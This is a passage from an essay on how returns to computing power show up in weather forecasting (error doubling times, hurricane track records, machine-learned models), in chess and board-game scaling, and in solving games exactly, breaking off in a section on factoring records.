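Halving the starting error adds $\tau$ days to $L$, however small the error already is, so a tenfold reduction adds $3.3\,\tau$ days. Weather forecasting could therefore have logarithmic returns to compute. If the starting error is a power law in compute, $e_0 \propto C^{-\beta}$, every tenfold increase in compute adds $3.3\,\beta\tau$ days.

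For tropical cyclone tracks, Landsea and Cangialosi cite error doubling times of about 45 hours, estimated in 1998, and about 40 hours, estimated in 2011. In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), Fuqing Zhang and colleagues ran the European Centre's 9 km ensemble and an American model with a 3 km grid from almost identical starting states, and measured how quickly the runs diverged. They concluded that useful forecasts of ordinary midlatitude weather now extend to about ten days, and that reducing the starting error tenfold would add up to five more. A five-day gain implies a doubling time of about 36 hours, close to the figures for cyclones.

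If the doubling time were fixed, there would be no final limit to how far ahead forecasts could reach, because each further halving of the initial error would add another $\tau$ days. But in 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors in small features of the atmosphere double faster than errors in large ones. An error in the position of a thundercloud grows within hours and then disturbs the larger weather around it.

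Turbulence theory provides a simple version of the argument. Physicists describe the motion of the air as a mixture of eddies of many sizes. Over the range of sizes in which kinetic energy falls with wavenumber $k$ (the inverse of size) as $k^{-5/3}$, an eddy of size $\ell$ turns over in a time proportional to $\ell^{2/3}$. Suppose an error takes one day to spread from features of 500 km to features of 1,000 km. The step from 250 to 500 km then takes only 0.63 of a day, the step before that 0.40, and so on down. The total is

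$$1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 2^{-2/3}} \approx 2.7 \text{ days}$$

In this example, the error would reach the largest features after one day if observations were perfect down to 500 km, and after only 2.7 days if they were perfect down to a millimetre.

The real atmosphere is more predictable at large scales. A reviewer quoted by Landsea and Cangialosi pointed out that in ordinary weather systems the energy falls as $k^{-3}$. Turnover time then doesn't depend on size, so each halving of the error's scale extends the forecast by the same amount. The reviewer thought Lorenz's picture oversimplified because errors spread rapidly only in smaller features. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless found a finite limit in their simulations, and their estimate of ten days plus five agrees with the traditional figure of about two weeks.

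### Have hurricane tracks levelled off?

Landsea and Cangialosi had good reasons to ask whether tropical cyclone track forecasts had reached the limits of predictability. The average error of a three-day Atlantic track forecast had fallen from about 300 nautical miles in 1990 to 100 in 2016. If errors kept falling at that rate, they would reach zero within a decade or two, which is impossible. From 2012 to 2016, five-day errors showed no downward trend.

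They also checked whether the storms had simply become harder to predict. Forecasters do this with a model called CLIPER5, which knows a storm's current motion and how past storms behaved but nothing about the present atmosphere. If its error is $e_b$ and the official error is $e_f$, the skill of the official forecast is

$$s = 100 \times \frac{e_b - e_f}{e_b}$$

Measured this way, Atlantic forecasts didn't improve over those five years at 24, 72 or 120 hours.

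To estimate the limit, Landsea and Cangialosi started from the 12-hour forecast error and assumed that it doubles every 40 hours. The estimated limit was only slightly below the errors of the time, which would have reached it within five seasons if the long-term trend had continued. But the estimate is very sensitive to the doubling time. Between 12 and 120 hours, an error grows 6.5-fold if it doubles every 40 hours and twelvefold if it doubles every 30. With the shorter doubling time, Atlantic forecasts would already have been at their limit in 2016. Landsea and Cangialosi acknowledged that five years were too few for a meaningful significance test.

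Feifan Zhou of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Zoltan Toth of NOAA reanalysed the same data in *On the Prospects for Improved Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasts*. NOAA's *On the limits of tropical cyclone track prediction* (2020) summarises their finding that track errors grow exponentially with lead time and have shrunk exponentially over the years. Ten years of work reduce errors by as much as they grow in one day of lead time. Zhou and Toth expected this gain of a day per decade to continue for at least 25 years.

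The choice of unit explains a good part of the disagreement. If errors double every 40 hours, they grow by a factor of 1.5 in a day, and offsetting that growth over a decade requires cutting errors by about 4 per cent a year. The fall from 300 to 100 nautical miles over 26 years is also about 4 per cent a year. A 4 per cent cut removes 12 nautical miles from an error of 300 but only 4 from an error of 100. A chart in nautical miles therefore flattens even when the percentage rate of improvement hasn't changed, and a few noisy years can easily make it look like a plateau. This doesn't explain the flat skill scores, but five flat seasons could have been due to chance.

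In 2018 Cangialosi helped to raise the question of whether forecasts of storm tracks were reaching a limit, but later seasons suggest that they were still improving. Cangialosi and Martinez (2025), in *Forecast Verification Report*, found that official Atlantic track forecasts set accuracy records at every lead time in 2024. Results for 2025 were more mixed, according to Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*. Atlantic errors ranged from 20 nautical miles at 12 hours to 162 at five days, which was better than the average of the previous five years but not a record. In the eastern Pacific, errors were 15 to 30 per cent below the five-year average there, and the forecasts set records at many lead times from one to five days.

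The 2018 method, applied to the 2025 Atlantic errors, gives a five-day limit of about 130 nautical miles, still well below the actual error of 162. This limit is not a fixed minimum, because it falls whenever the 12-hour error falls.

Forecasts of a storm's strength have a more mixed record. Errors in Atlantic intensity forecasts in 2025 exceeded the five-year average, largely because many storms strengthened very rapidly, which is hard to predict. Forecast skill relative to a simple statistical baseline was still near its all-time high.

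### Forecasts from machine learning

Since 2022, developers have built successful weather models that contain no equations for the motion of air. Google DeepMind's GraphCast takes two states of the atmosphere, six hours apart, and predicts the state six hours later. It then uses that prediction as input for the next step. Its developers trained it on the ERA5 weather record, adjusting its parameters until its predictions matched what had come next. According to *GraphCast* (2022), the model makes a ten-day global forecast in under one minute, and it beat the best operational single forecasts on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures.

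A ten-day forecast takes GraphCast only 40 steps, because each step covers six hours instead of a few minutes. Its grid, spaced at a quarter of a degree, or about 28 km at the equator, is also coarser than the European Centre's. Training requires a lot of computation, but developers do it once and can then run any number of forecasts. Large ensembles therefore require little additional computation. Google DeepMind published GenCast, a model designed for ensembles, in 2024. The company's current model can produce 1,000 scenarios for each cyclone, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026).

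The European Centre's own machine-learned model, the AIFS, began producing single forecasts operationally in February 2025. An ensemble version, with 51 scenarios on a 31 km grid, followed in July. Haiden and colleagues estimate that the best machine-learned single forecasts lead the Centre's physics-based one by about a third of a day. That gain is useful, but it is about what three years of ordinary progress would bring. On NOAA's historical trend, it would correspond to about three times as much compute. The computation needed for each forecast has fallen far more than accuracy has improved.

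These models also still depend on the physics-based ones. Their training data, ERA5, comes from a physics-based system that fills the gaps between observations, and the AIFS starts each forecast from the analysis that the physics-based system produces. Haiden and colleagues found that the lead of machine-learned models tends to shrink unless developers retrain them on more recent analyses, and that one early model, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, had already fallen slightly behind the Centre's physics-based forecast. In *AI-DOP*, Boucher, Alexe and colleagues (2026) try to remove this dependence by predicting future weather directly from observations. They have shown that such a model can produce medium-range forecasts, but the work is still at the research stage.

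Hurricanes have been the most visible test of AI forecasting. The National Hurricane Center first used AI models routinely in 2025. Cangialosi and colleagues report that in the Atlantic that year, Google DeepMind's ensemble average was slightly more accurate than the official track forecast from 12 to 72 hours ahead, although it was not available for the first two storms. In the eastern Pacific, it did especially well from two to five days ahead.

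The gap was larger in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) gives figures up to 6 September from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center. Across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, DeepMind's track errors at five days were up to 30 per cent smaller than those of the official forecasts. If errors double every 40 hours, a 30 per cent reduction equals about 21 hours of lead time. In a paper in *Nature*, Google DeepMind (2026) claims an average gain of one day over earlier models, or about a decade of normal progress. That is close to the 21-hour estimate, though the two figures use different baselines.

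Most of the evidence for 2026 comes from the Pacific. The Atlantic produced only ten named storms and one hurricane, Isaias, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), too few to support firm conclusions. The comparison is also a little unfair to the human forecasters, who deliberately change their predictions gradually, accepting some loss of accuracy, because officials planning an evacuation need a forecast that doesn't swing back and forth every six hours. For Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September, DeepMind had the smallest track errors, but its early forecasts jumped around much more than the official ones. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

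Jumpiness may not be a general fault of machine learning, since Haiden and colleagues found the AIFS generally less jumpy than the physics-based model. A more serious weakness is predicting storm intensity. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that in 2025 the AIFS predicted hurricane tracks better than its physics-based counterpart but had essentially no skill on intensity. It greatly underestimated how strong the storms would become. In August 2026 the European Centre introduced a correction that reduced the intensity error by a factor of three in tests on the 2025 season, but it applied only to the single forecast, not the ensemble.

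A coarse grid probably accounts for some of this, because a hurricane's strongest winds occupy a narrow ring that a 31 km cell averages away. Training for a small average error can also favour smooth forecasts. If a storm could end up in either of two places, a forecast of a weak storm spread over both often scores better than a forecast of a strong storm in the wrong one. Machine learning can do better, as DeepMind's model produced intensity forecasts about as good as the official ones in 2026. The best intensity forecasts that season, however, came from HCCA, which combines several models and corrects their known biases.

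### A claim of skill beyond 30 days

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used GraphCast to challenge the two-week limit. For twice-daily forecasts throughout 2020, they searched for the starting state from which GraphCast would best reproduce the weather that followed. The corrected starting states reduced the error at ten days by 86 per cent on average, and the forecasts retained some skill for more than 30 days.

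Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the search used the weather that the forecasts were supposed to predict. The search could also adjust over five million numbers in each of the model's two starting states, since the small version of GraphCast has 82 values at each point of a one-degree grid. With that many numbers to adjust, a search can find a starting state that makes up for the model's own mistakes, even if the real atmosphere was never in that state.

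Vonich and Hakim tested for this by giving GraphCast's corrected starting states to Pangu-Weather. Pangu-Weather's forecast error fell by at most 21 per cent, at four days, so much of the correction was probably specific to GraphCast. But some of it carried over, and the corrections were broad and coherent, mainly a stronger circulation of air between the equator and the subtropics. They may therefore also have fixed real errors in the starting states.

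Another problem with using GraphCast to test Lorenz's argument is that the model may not reproduce the fast growth of small errors on which the argument depends. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2023), Tobias Selz and George Craig introduced tiny errors into Pangu-Weather and found that the rapid early growth was missing. A model with this defect would make the atmosphere look predictable without limit, whether or not it is. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), which uses GraphCast's small version for experiments of up to 32 days, restricts its findings to large weather systems because the one-degree grid can't represent smaller ones.

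Vonich and Hakim claim only that such starting states exist. They leave open whether anyone could identify one in time for a real forecast, which is the question the traditional limit is about. Even in a chaotic system, some starting state may match the real weather for a month, but a forecaster has to pick it out from countless others that look the same on the day and soon produce different weather.

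### Compute, observations and chaos

Destination Earth, a European project, provides a direct test of extra compute. It runs the European Centre's model every day with a grid spacing of 4.4 km instead of 9 km, which takes roughly eight times the calculation. Haiden and colleagues report that its errors in surface temperature and wind are a few per cent smaller. If "a few" means three, the elasticity is about −0.015. The elasticity from NOAA's historical data was −0.04, which would mean an 8 per cent reduction in errors for the same increase in compute. The two systems may differ in more than their grids, and the measures are not quite the same, but the comparison suggests that a finer grid alone reduces errors much less than the historical trend implies.

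The AIFS ensemble also suggests that grid spacing is not the main constraint on forecasting the large patterns that determine most of next week's weather. In its first two months of operation, it clearly outperformed the physics-based ensemble on temperature, even though its grid cells were more than three times as wide. Grid spacing matters much more for forecasting the strength of hurricanes. When the European Centre refined its ensemble's grid from 18 to 9 km, its intensity errors improved significantly relative to ERA5.

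Better starting states probably improve forecasts of large patterns more than finer grids do, and they don't always require new instruments. Before the upgrade of November 2024, the European Centre's main analysis of the atmosphere did not use the air temperatures that ordinary weather stations already reported. Adding them greatly improved short-range temperature forecasts, especially in the northern winter. For hurricanes, better observations may be harder to get. Landsea and Cangialosi noted that the error in a storm's initial position fell around the year 2000, when forecasters gained better access to microwave satellite images, and then stayed at 8 to 10 nautical miles for over 15 years.

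Compute and the quality of the starting state are not entirely separate constraints, because fitting millions of observations to a model is itself a huge calculation. Chaos determines how much lead time any improvement adds. Errors double every 36 to 40 hours, so halving the starting error would add less than two days. Forecasts are still improving, however. If Zhang and colleagues are right that five more days are possible, and forecasts keep gaining one day per decade, forecasts of large weather systems will reach their limit in about fifty years. The limit for thunderstorms is much closer, and Zhang and colleagues saw far less room for improvement in forecasting them.

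## Chess, Go and other board games

A chess program always has the exact position on the board and rules that don't change, whereas weather forecasters never have the exact state of the atmosphere. Only the amount of calculation keeps the program from playing perfectly. Anyone can also test the effect of more computing power directly, instead of inferring it from historical records, by running one program at several speeds, having the versions play thousands of games against each other, and counting the wins.

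### How look-ahead search works

A traditional chess program builds a tree of its own legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on. It can't follow every line to the end of the game, so it stops at some depth and gives each of the positions it reaches there a score, called the evaluation, for example by counting the pieces on each side. The program then works backwards through the tree, assuming that each side picks its best move, until it has a score for every move it could play now.

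Programmers measure depth in plies, where one ply is one move by one side. Suppose every position offers ten moves worth examining, so that the branching factor is 10. A program that can examine a million positions per move then searches 6 plies deep, because $10^6$ is a million. With ten million positions it reaches 7 plies, and with a billion it reaches 9. If each ply adds 200 Elo points, a thousandfold increase in compute adds 600. In general, with a branching factor $b$, a gain of $e$ points per ply and $C$ positions examined, the rating is

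$$R = R_0 + e\,\frac{\log_{10} C}{\log_{10} b}$$

The extra computation needed to search one ply deeper follows from the shape of the game tree, as the chess programming wiki's *Playing Strength* explains, but the gain in playing strength is known only from observation. In the late 1970s Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle, had it play twenty-game matches against a copy that searched one ply deeper. The three-ply version scored 4 points out of 20 against the four-ply version, a deficit of about 240 Elo points. The four-ply version scored 5.5 against the five-ply version, a deficit of about 170. Twenty games are too few for precise numbers. A common estimate at the time was 250 points per ply with a branching factor of 5.5, or about 100 points for each doubling of speed.

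A steady gain may arise because the deeper searcher always sees one ply further than its opponent. But when both sides already search deeply, one more ply probably changes the choice of move less often. Ken Thompson did find that the gain per ply shrank once ratings passed about 2,000.

Programmers have since made the tree much narrower. Once a program has found a reply that refutes a move, it can ignore the other replies, and modern programs also drop moves that merely look unpromising. According to *Useful data*, a collection of measurements from the developers of the free chess program Stockfish, Stockfish 17 examined 631,000 positions to reach a depth of 20 from the opening position and 6.3 million to reach 30. The ten extra plies took only ten times the compute, or a factor of 1.26 per ply.

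A narrower tree saves more the deeper the program searches. Stockfish 10, from 2018, needed about 7 times as many positions as Stockfish 17 to reach a depth of 20, 21 times as many for 30, and 338 times as many for 49. (The comparison is rough, because the newer version skips more moves on the way to the same nominal depth.)

### Ratings and the strength behind them

If player $i$ has Elo rating $r_i$ and player $j$ has rating $r_j$, the expected score of player $i$, counting a draw as half a point, is

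$$E_i = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}$$

In terms of Bradley-Terry strength $\gamma$, the rating is $r = 400 \log_{10} \gamma$. If each tenfold increase in compute adds $c$ points, Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, show that

$$\gamma \propto C^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{c}{400}$$

and the expected score depends only on the ratio of the two players' compute:

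$$E_i = \frac{1}{1 + (C_j/C_i)^{\alpha}}$$

If a tenfold increase in compute adds 220 points, $\alpha$ is 0.55, and a player with twice its opponent's compute can expect to score 59 per cent. If it adds 400 points, or about 120 per doubling, $\alpha$ is 1 and the expected score is 67 per cent. Above 400 points per tenfold increase, strength has increasing returns.

In chess, doubling the compute does not improve a beginner and a champion by the same amount, so the line relating playing strength to doublings of compute is not truly straight.

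### One chess program at many speeds

Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, had the 2016 chess program Stockfish 8 play 10,000 games against slower copies of itself and against older programs. Hippke simulated slower computers by limiting the number of positions Stockfish could examine. The table shows some of the resulting ratings at eightfold steps in speed, measured in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). The last two columns apply the Elo formula to an opponent rated 2,850, Hippke's figure for Garry Kasparov.

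| Speed in MIPS | Rating | Strength relative to Kasparov | Expected score against Kasparov |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1,910 | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| 34 | 2,671 | 0.36 | 26% |
| 273 | 3,051 | 3.2 | 76% |
| 2,184 | 3,225 | 8.7 | 90% |
| 17,476 | 3,318 | 15 | 94% |
| 139,814 | 3,407 | 25 | 96% |

The eightfold steps add 761, 380, 174, 93 and 89 rating points, so the rating curve is much flatter at the top than at the bottom. Strength grows more than eightfold in each of the first two steps and less than threefold in each of the others. Measured by strength rather than rating, Stockfish 8 had increasing returns until it was a little stronger than the world champion and diminishing returns after that.

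When a chess engine's search is very small, the rating gain from each doubling grows as the search gets larger. On the computer chess forum TalkChess, Blass noted in *stockfish increasing returns with low nodes* that going from 100 positions per move to 200 added only 40 rating points, while going from 3,125 to 6,250 added 286. A search of 100 positions is probably too shallow to detect simple threats, and doubling it doesn't help much. In the largest searches, the gain per doubling almost disappears, according to *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, which is based on more than 110,000 games. It also found that fewer than 100,000 positions per move are enough to match a top human.

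The exact point where increasing returns end is uncertain, partly because games between versions of one program exaggerate the difference between them. In Stockfish's own tests, version 13 rated 631 points above version 3, but the gap is 379 points on a rating list that includes many other programs. Ratings of programs and humans also come from largely separate pools of players.

The experiment also shows that better software could have done much more with old hardware. IBM's Deep Blue needed a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips to beat Kasparov in 1997. Stockfish 8 reaches Kasparov's level at 68 MIPS, about the speed of a 486 desktop computer from 1994. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke estimates that Stockfish 8 would have a rating of about 3,000 on a 300 MHz Pentium II, an ordinary processor of 1997.

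### Old programs on new machines

Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, offered prizes of up to $10,000 for an experiment comparing old and new chess programs on both old and new hardware. Each program should be designed for the computers of its day. The experimenter first runs the old program on its own hardware and finds how little compute the new one needs to match it. The experimenter then runs the new program on its own hardware and finds how much compute the old one needs to match it. The compute saved in the first test reflects software that is better even on small machines. The compute saved in the second also includes the benefit of designing software for bigger machines, which a test on old hardware alone misses.

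To compare hardware and software under the old conditions, Christiano used Hippke's data on Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer chess championship. Stockfish 8 could have won that event with about a fiftieth of Fritz's compute, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a factor of 1,000. Hardware had therefore contributed more than software at a 1995 level of play.

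In 2021 Hippke ran Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, against Stockfish 13 on a modern processor. Rebel won none of the 1,911 games and drew 18, which puts it about 940 rating points behind. Rebel's rating rose from 2,415 on a 90 MHz Pentium to about 2,690 on the modern processor, a gain of roughly 270 points from nearly 200 times the compute. The extra compute accounts for 23 per cent of the 1,215-point gap between Rebel on the Pentium and Stockfish on the modern processor.

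Rebel therefore gained about 120 points per tenfold increase in compute, half the 242 that Thompson, Ge and Manso estimated from chess history. This is at the lower end of the range that Grace's estimate of software progress implies, although the match result alone has an uncertainty of 63 points. At 120 points per tenfold increase, Rebel would need about 70 million times more compute to catch up with Stockfish, and probably more, because the gains would keep shrinking. Stockfish could match the modernised Rebel with one 800th of its positions.

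The contribution of hardware looks larger over a shorter period. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times the compute to match Stockfish 13. A computer eight times faster, roughly what eight years of hardware progress had provided for the same money, closed half of the gap between them on the independent rating list. The same gain is 30 per cent of the 631-point gap in Stockfish's own tests. Hippke concluded that the contribution of hardware is not a fixed percentage, because an old program benefits less and less from each faster generation of machines.

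Each program gains less and less from more computing power, but ratings rose steadily for decades because programmers kept replacing old programs with ones that made better use of the latest machines.

Some of what these experiments count as software is compute that developers used earlier. Since version 12, Stockfish has evaluated positions with a small neural network that its developers first had to train. Christiano chose Stockfish 8 to avoid this problem, but it affects Hippke's matches with Stockfish 13. In Go the effect is much larger. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that KataGo, a Go program with a neural network, plays at a strong amateur level on a single processor core with almost no search. Older programs could not reach that level even on large computing clusters. Measuring only the compute used during a game would miss most of the calculation behind KataGo's play.

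### Training compute in Hex, Connect Four and Pentago

AlphaZero, a method that DeepMind published in 2017, makes this earlier calculation easy to measure. A neural network suggests promising moves and evaluates positions, and a tree search uses it to choose better moves than the network would choose alone. The program learns by playing against itself and needs no human games. Its developers train the network to imitate the results of the search, and the improved network then guides the next round of games.

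In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero networks to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 cells. In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones saved 2,800 versions of the networks at different stages of training and had every pair play 1,024 games. The program MoHex plays perfectly on boards this small, so Jones could set perfect play at zero and measure how far below it each network was.

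For each board size, the best rating at a given amount of training compute was flat at first, then rose in a nearly straight line, and levelled off at perfect play. During the rise, each tenfold increase in compute added about 500 points. On the 9×9 board, Jones's fitted line rises above random play at about $4 \times 10^{12}$ operations and reaches perfect play at about $1.6 \times 10^{16}$. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. The slope was the same for every size, so results from small boards predicted the curves for larger ones well.

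A slope of 500 points gives an $\alpha$ of 1.25, which means increasing returns in strength. Jones summarised the result more loosely, saying that a player with twice the compute wins about two-thirds of the games, which corresponds to an $\alpha$ of 1. Jones compared this with a toy game in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins exactly two-thirds of the time. Perhaps training gives a Hex program a stock of strategies in proportion to its compute, and the player with the better strategy wins, but Jones admitted that the match could be a coincidence.

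Neumann and Gros did a similar study with Connect Four and with Pentago, in which players try to make a line of five and rotate a quarter of the board after each turn. They calculated ratings for 1,326 and 714 trained programs respectively. The two games differ a lot, with at most 7 possible moves per turn in Connect Four and up to 288 in Pentago, but the results were almost identical:

| Power law | Connect Four | Pentago |
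|---|---|---|
| Strength against training compute | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Strength against network size, with ample training | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Best network size against training compute | 0.62 | 0.63 |

An exponent of 0.55 corresponds to 220 points per tenfold increase in compute, less than half the slope in Hex. Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference. It might come from the games or from the networks, because Jones varied both the depth and width of the networks, while Neumann and Gros varied only the width. Results from three small games are not yet enough to predict the slope for a new one.

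The exponents also imply how to divide training compute between network size and training length. With ten times the compute, the network should be about four times as large, and training should stop long before the network stops improving. Neumann and Gros noted that DeepMind's networks were much smaller than this rule implies. If the rule also applies to Go and chess, networks up to a hundred times as large could have played better after the same amount of training. However, a larger network needs more compute during a game, so a small one may still be sensible when playing time is limited.

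In both games, the straight line ended only near perfect play. In Connect Four, the largest networks came within ten points of a solver program that plays perfectly, and making them even larger brought no improvement. The gains stop there because more compute cannot improve the play of a program that already makes no mistakes.

Training compute can also replace compute used during the game. On the 9×9 Hex board, Jones found that a program with ten times more training could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search. A program that had examined 64 positions per move would then need only about four. Whether this saves compute overall depends on how many games the program will play. The extra training uses nine times the original training compute and saves fourteen-fifteenths of the search, so it reduces total compute once the original program would have used nearly ten times its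 training compute on playing. No further search can be replaced once the program examines only one position per move.

Jones had thought that a program needs much less compute during a game than in training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones then suggested that this is possible because a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to prepare the program for all of them. That is also why training is so useful for a program that plays many games.

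### Draws and the ceiling in chess

There is no perfect chess player to compare programs with, so nobody knows how far the best ones are from perfect play. Draws also hide differences between strong programs. If 90 per cent of games are drawn and the better program wins all the others, it scores 55 per cent, and its lead is only 35 Elo points. According to a copy of the Stockfish project's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the best programs draw nearly all their games when they start from the normal position and have plenty of time. Testers therefore use openings that give one side an advantage, and have each program play both sides.

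Stockfish's developers tested Stockfish 17 against Stockfish 14. The newer version had one minute per game plus 0.6 seconds per move. They then gave the older version four and eight times as long. Each row below comes from 35,840 pairs of games per set of openings, with the two programs swapping sides within each pair.

| Time for Stockfish 14 | Lead of 17 in Elo, balanced openings | Lead in Elo, unbalanced openings | Tied pairs, balanced openings | Lead in pair score, balanced / unbalanced |
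|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 72 | 164 | 62% | 205 / 221 |
| 4 times | 19 | 88 | 87% | 100 / 98 |
| 8 times | 7 | 46 | 92% | 48 / 50 |

The pair score in the last column is 100 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of pairs won to pairs lost. It ignores tied pairs and counts a pair double when one program wins both games. A lead of 200 means the better program wins a hundred pairs for each one it loses.

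Much of the apparent plateau in Stockfish 14's gains from extra time comes from draws. With balanced openings, the first two doublings of its time were worth about 26 Elo points each, and the third was worth 12. With unbalanced openings, the first two doublings were worth 38 points each and the third 42, with no sign of a plateau. The pair score also rose steadily, by around 50 to 60 points per doubling in both sets of openings.

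Returns diminish at longer thinking times, though by less than the Elo figures from balanced openings suggest. On the pair score, a doubling added about 66 points in ten-second games and 55 in one-minute games. In Elo with balanced openings, the gain from a doubling fell by half, from 41 points to 21. These figures are for a 2021 version playing short games, and top tournaments use far more compute per move.

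A forecaster also has to choose whether to measure the progress between the two versions in Elo or in compute. With unbalanced openings and equal time, Stockfish 17 led Stockfish 14 by about 165 Elo points in both the ten-second and the one-minute games. To match Stockfish 17, Stockfish 14 needed 6 times as long in the ten-second games, and the developers estimate that it would need 16 times as long in the one-minute games. The software improvement was therefore the same in Elo at both speeds but nearly three times as large in compute in the slower games, as one would expect from a narrower search tree.

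Ratings from the Computer Chess Index (2026) also show the compression. Between versions 10 and 18 (January 2026), Stockfish gained 424 points at the index's shortest time control and 272 at its longest. Either the longer games are closer to the ceiling or more of them end in draws, and the ratings alone don't show which.

The gain also depends on how a user adds compute. In an older test, giving Stockfish eight times as long to search added 218 points, while using eight processor threads for the original time added 179. Eight threads are slightly less effective than one thread running eight times as fast because they repeat some of each other's work.

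### Three readings of one history

The ratings of the best chess programs rose by about 38 points a year for decades, with no unusual jump when they passed the best humans. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* describes fairly regular progress since the first complete program of 1951 and treats Deep Blue's victory in 1997 as the point at which computers became superhuman. A yearly record of only whether a computer could beat the world champion in a match would hide this steady progress, showing over forty years of failure and then success every year since.

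The expected score of a program against a human champion falls between these two descriptions. If a program improves by 38 points a year and matches the champion's rating in some year, its expected score would have been 10 per cent ten years earlier and would be 90 per cent ten years later. Most of the change in score happens within those two decades, even though the rating rises by the same amount every year.

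When the top chess programs had just caught up with the top grandmasters, their ratings were clearly trending upwards, but their results against grandmasters were close to even and gave little reason to expect them to pull ahead. People at the time could easily misjudge what would happen next. *Chess*, a post on the programming blog Coding Horror, quotes a forecaster from that period who called the situation a "state of dynamic balance". The forecaster was not convinced that computers would race ahead, since the best humans seemed to be improving equally fast, and the blogger tended to agree.

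Stockfish's developers write that its lead over humans is so large that it can hardly be measured, because a human would have to keep playing until he had at least a handful of draws and wins. If the lead were 800 Elo points and ten times the compute added another 100, Stockfish's expected score against the human champion would rise from 99.0 to 99.4 per cent.

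## Solving games exactly, factoring numbers and proof by search

A chess program that searches one ply deeper usually plays slightly better, even though it never reaches the end of the game tree. To prove who wins with perfect play, however, a program has to search enough of the tree that nothing it left out could change the result. The answer is unknown until the program reaches that point, and searching further can't improve it.

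Suppose a lock has $n$ switches, each up or down, and exactly one of the $2^n$ settings opens it. With $C$ tries, the largest lock that someone can be sure of opening has

$$n = \log_2 C \approx 3.3\,\log_{10} C$$

switches, rounded down. Ten times the compute therefore adds about 3.3 switches. A trillion tries are enough for 39 switches, ten trillion for 43 and a hundred trillion for 46. A single lock with 45 switches is a threshold problem, because ten trillion tries don't guarantee success and a hundred trillion are more than enough. The family of locks, measured by the largest one within reach, shows logarithmic returns.

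Luck can make the threshold less sharp. Someone who tries half the settings in random order has an even chance of opening the lock. But proving that no setting works requires trying all of them.

### Checkers and Othello

Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) worked for eighteen years to prove, in *Checkers Is Solved*, that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. They solved the game "weakly", by finding a strategy that never loses from the starting position. A strong solution would give the right result for all $5 \times 10^{20}$ possible positions.

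The team worked forward from the start of the game and backward from the end. Working backward, it calculated the result of every position with one piece on the board, then two, and so on up to ten. There are 406 billion positions with eight pieces, 4 trillion with nine and 35 trillion with ten, so by then each additional piece took about ten times as much compute. Building the databases of results for up to eight pieces took from 1989 to 1996. The team then stopped because the rest was still too hard. When it started again in 2001, it rebuilt the same databases in a month.

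The team searched forwards from the starting position until every line that mattered reached a position in the databases. The search covered roughly $10^{14}$ positions, with an average of 50 computers running continuously in the final year.

The team's program, Chinook, was already much stronger than any human by 1996, and grandmasters had believed for decades that the game was a draw. Most of the benefit to playing strength came early, but the computation did not yield a proof of the draw until 2007. The work was useful before it was finished, since Chinook used part of the eight-piece database in its 1994 match against the world champion, Marion Tinsley.

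Othello has about $10^{28}$ positions, twenty million times as many as checkers. In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) claims to have weakly solved the game and found that it is a draw, like checkers. Takizawa picked 2,587 early positions whose results would together determine the game's result, then reduced the task to solving 1.5 billion later positions with 36 empty squares. A modified version of the existing program Edax solved these by searching $1.5 \times 10^{18}$ positions. At the search speed Takizawa gives, this would take one 3 GHz processor core about 1,300 years.

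Much of that time went to positions in which one side seemed clearly ahead. A program built only to play well could have skipped them, but a proof has to cover them because the estimate of who is ahead might be wrong.

The Othello claim comes from a preprint by a single author, Takizawa, who published the code and raw data so others can recompute any part of the result. Takizawa acknowledged that the result only just meets the definition of a weak solution. For some positions, the program still needs a great deal of computation to find the right move.

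In both games, the number of positions searched was close to the two-thirds power of the total number. Chess has between $10^{40}$ and $10^{50}$ positions. If it followed the same pattern, solving it would mean searching $10^{27}$ to $10^{33}$ positions, at least several hundred million times as many as in the Othello search. Two games are a weak basis for this estimate, but the result fits Takizawa's view that chess may need theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster computers.

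### Factoring records

Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product is hard, and RSA encryption depends on that difficulty. The best method known for large numbers is the number field sieve. It looks for two numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by $N$, the number to be factored. For $N = 91$, the square of 10 is 100, which leaves a remainder of 9, the square of 3. So 91 divides $10^2 - 3^2$, which is $(10 - 3)(10 + 3)$, and the factors are 7 and 13.

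For a number with hundreds of digits, nobody can find such a pair directly. The sieve instead collects billions of "relations", each built from numbers whose prime factors are all fairly small. A large calculation then finds a set of relations whose product is a square on both sides. A run that stops halfway through collecting relations gives no digits of the factors.

Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm*, give the cost as

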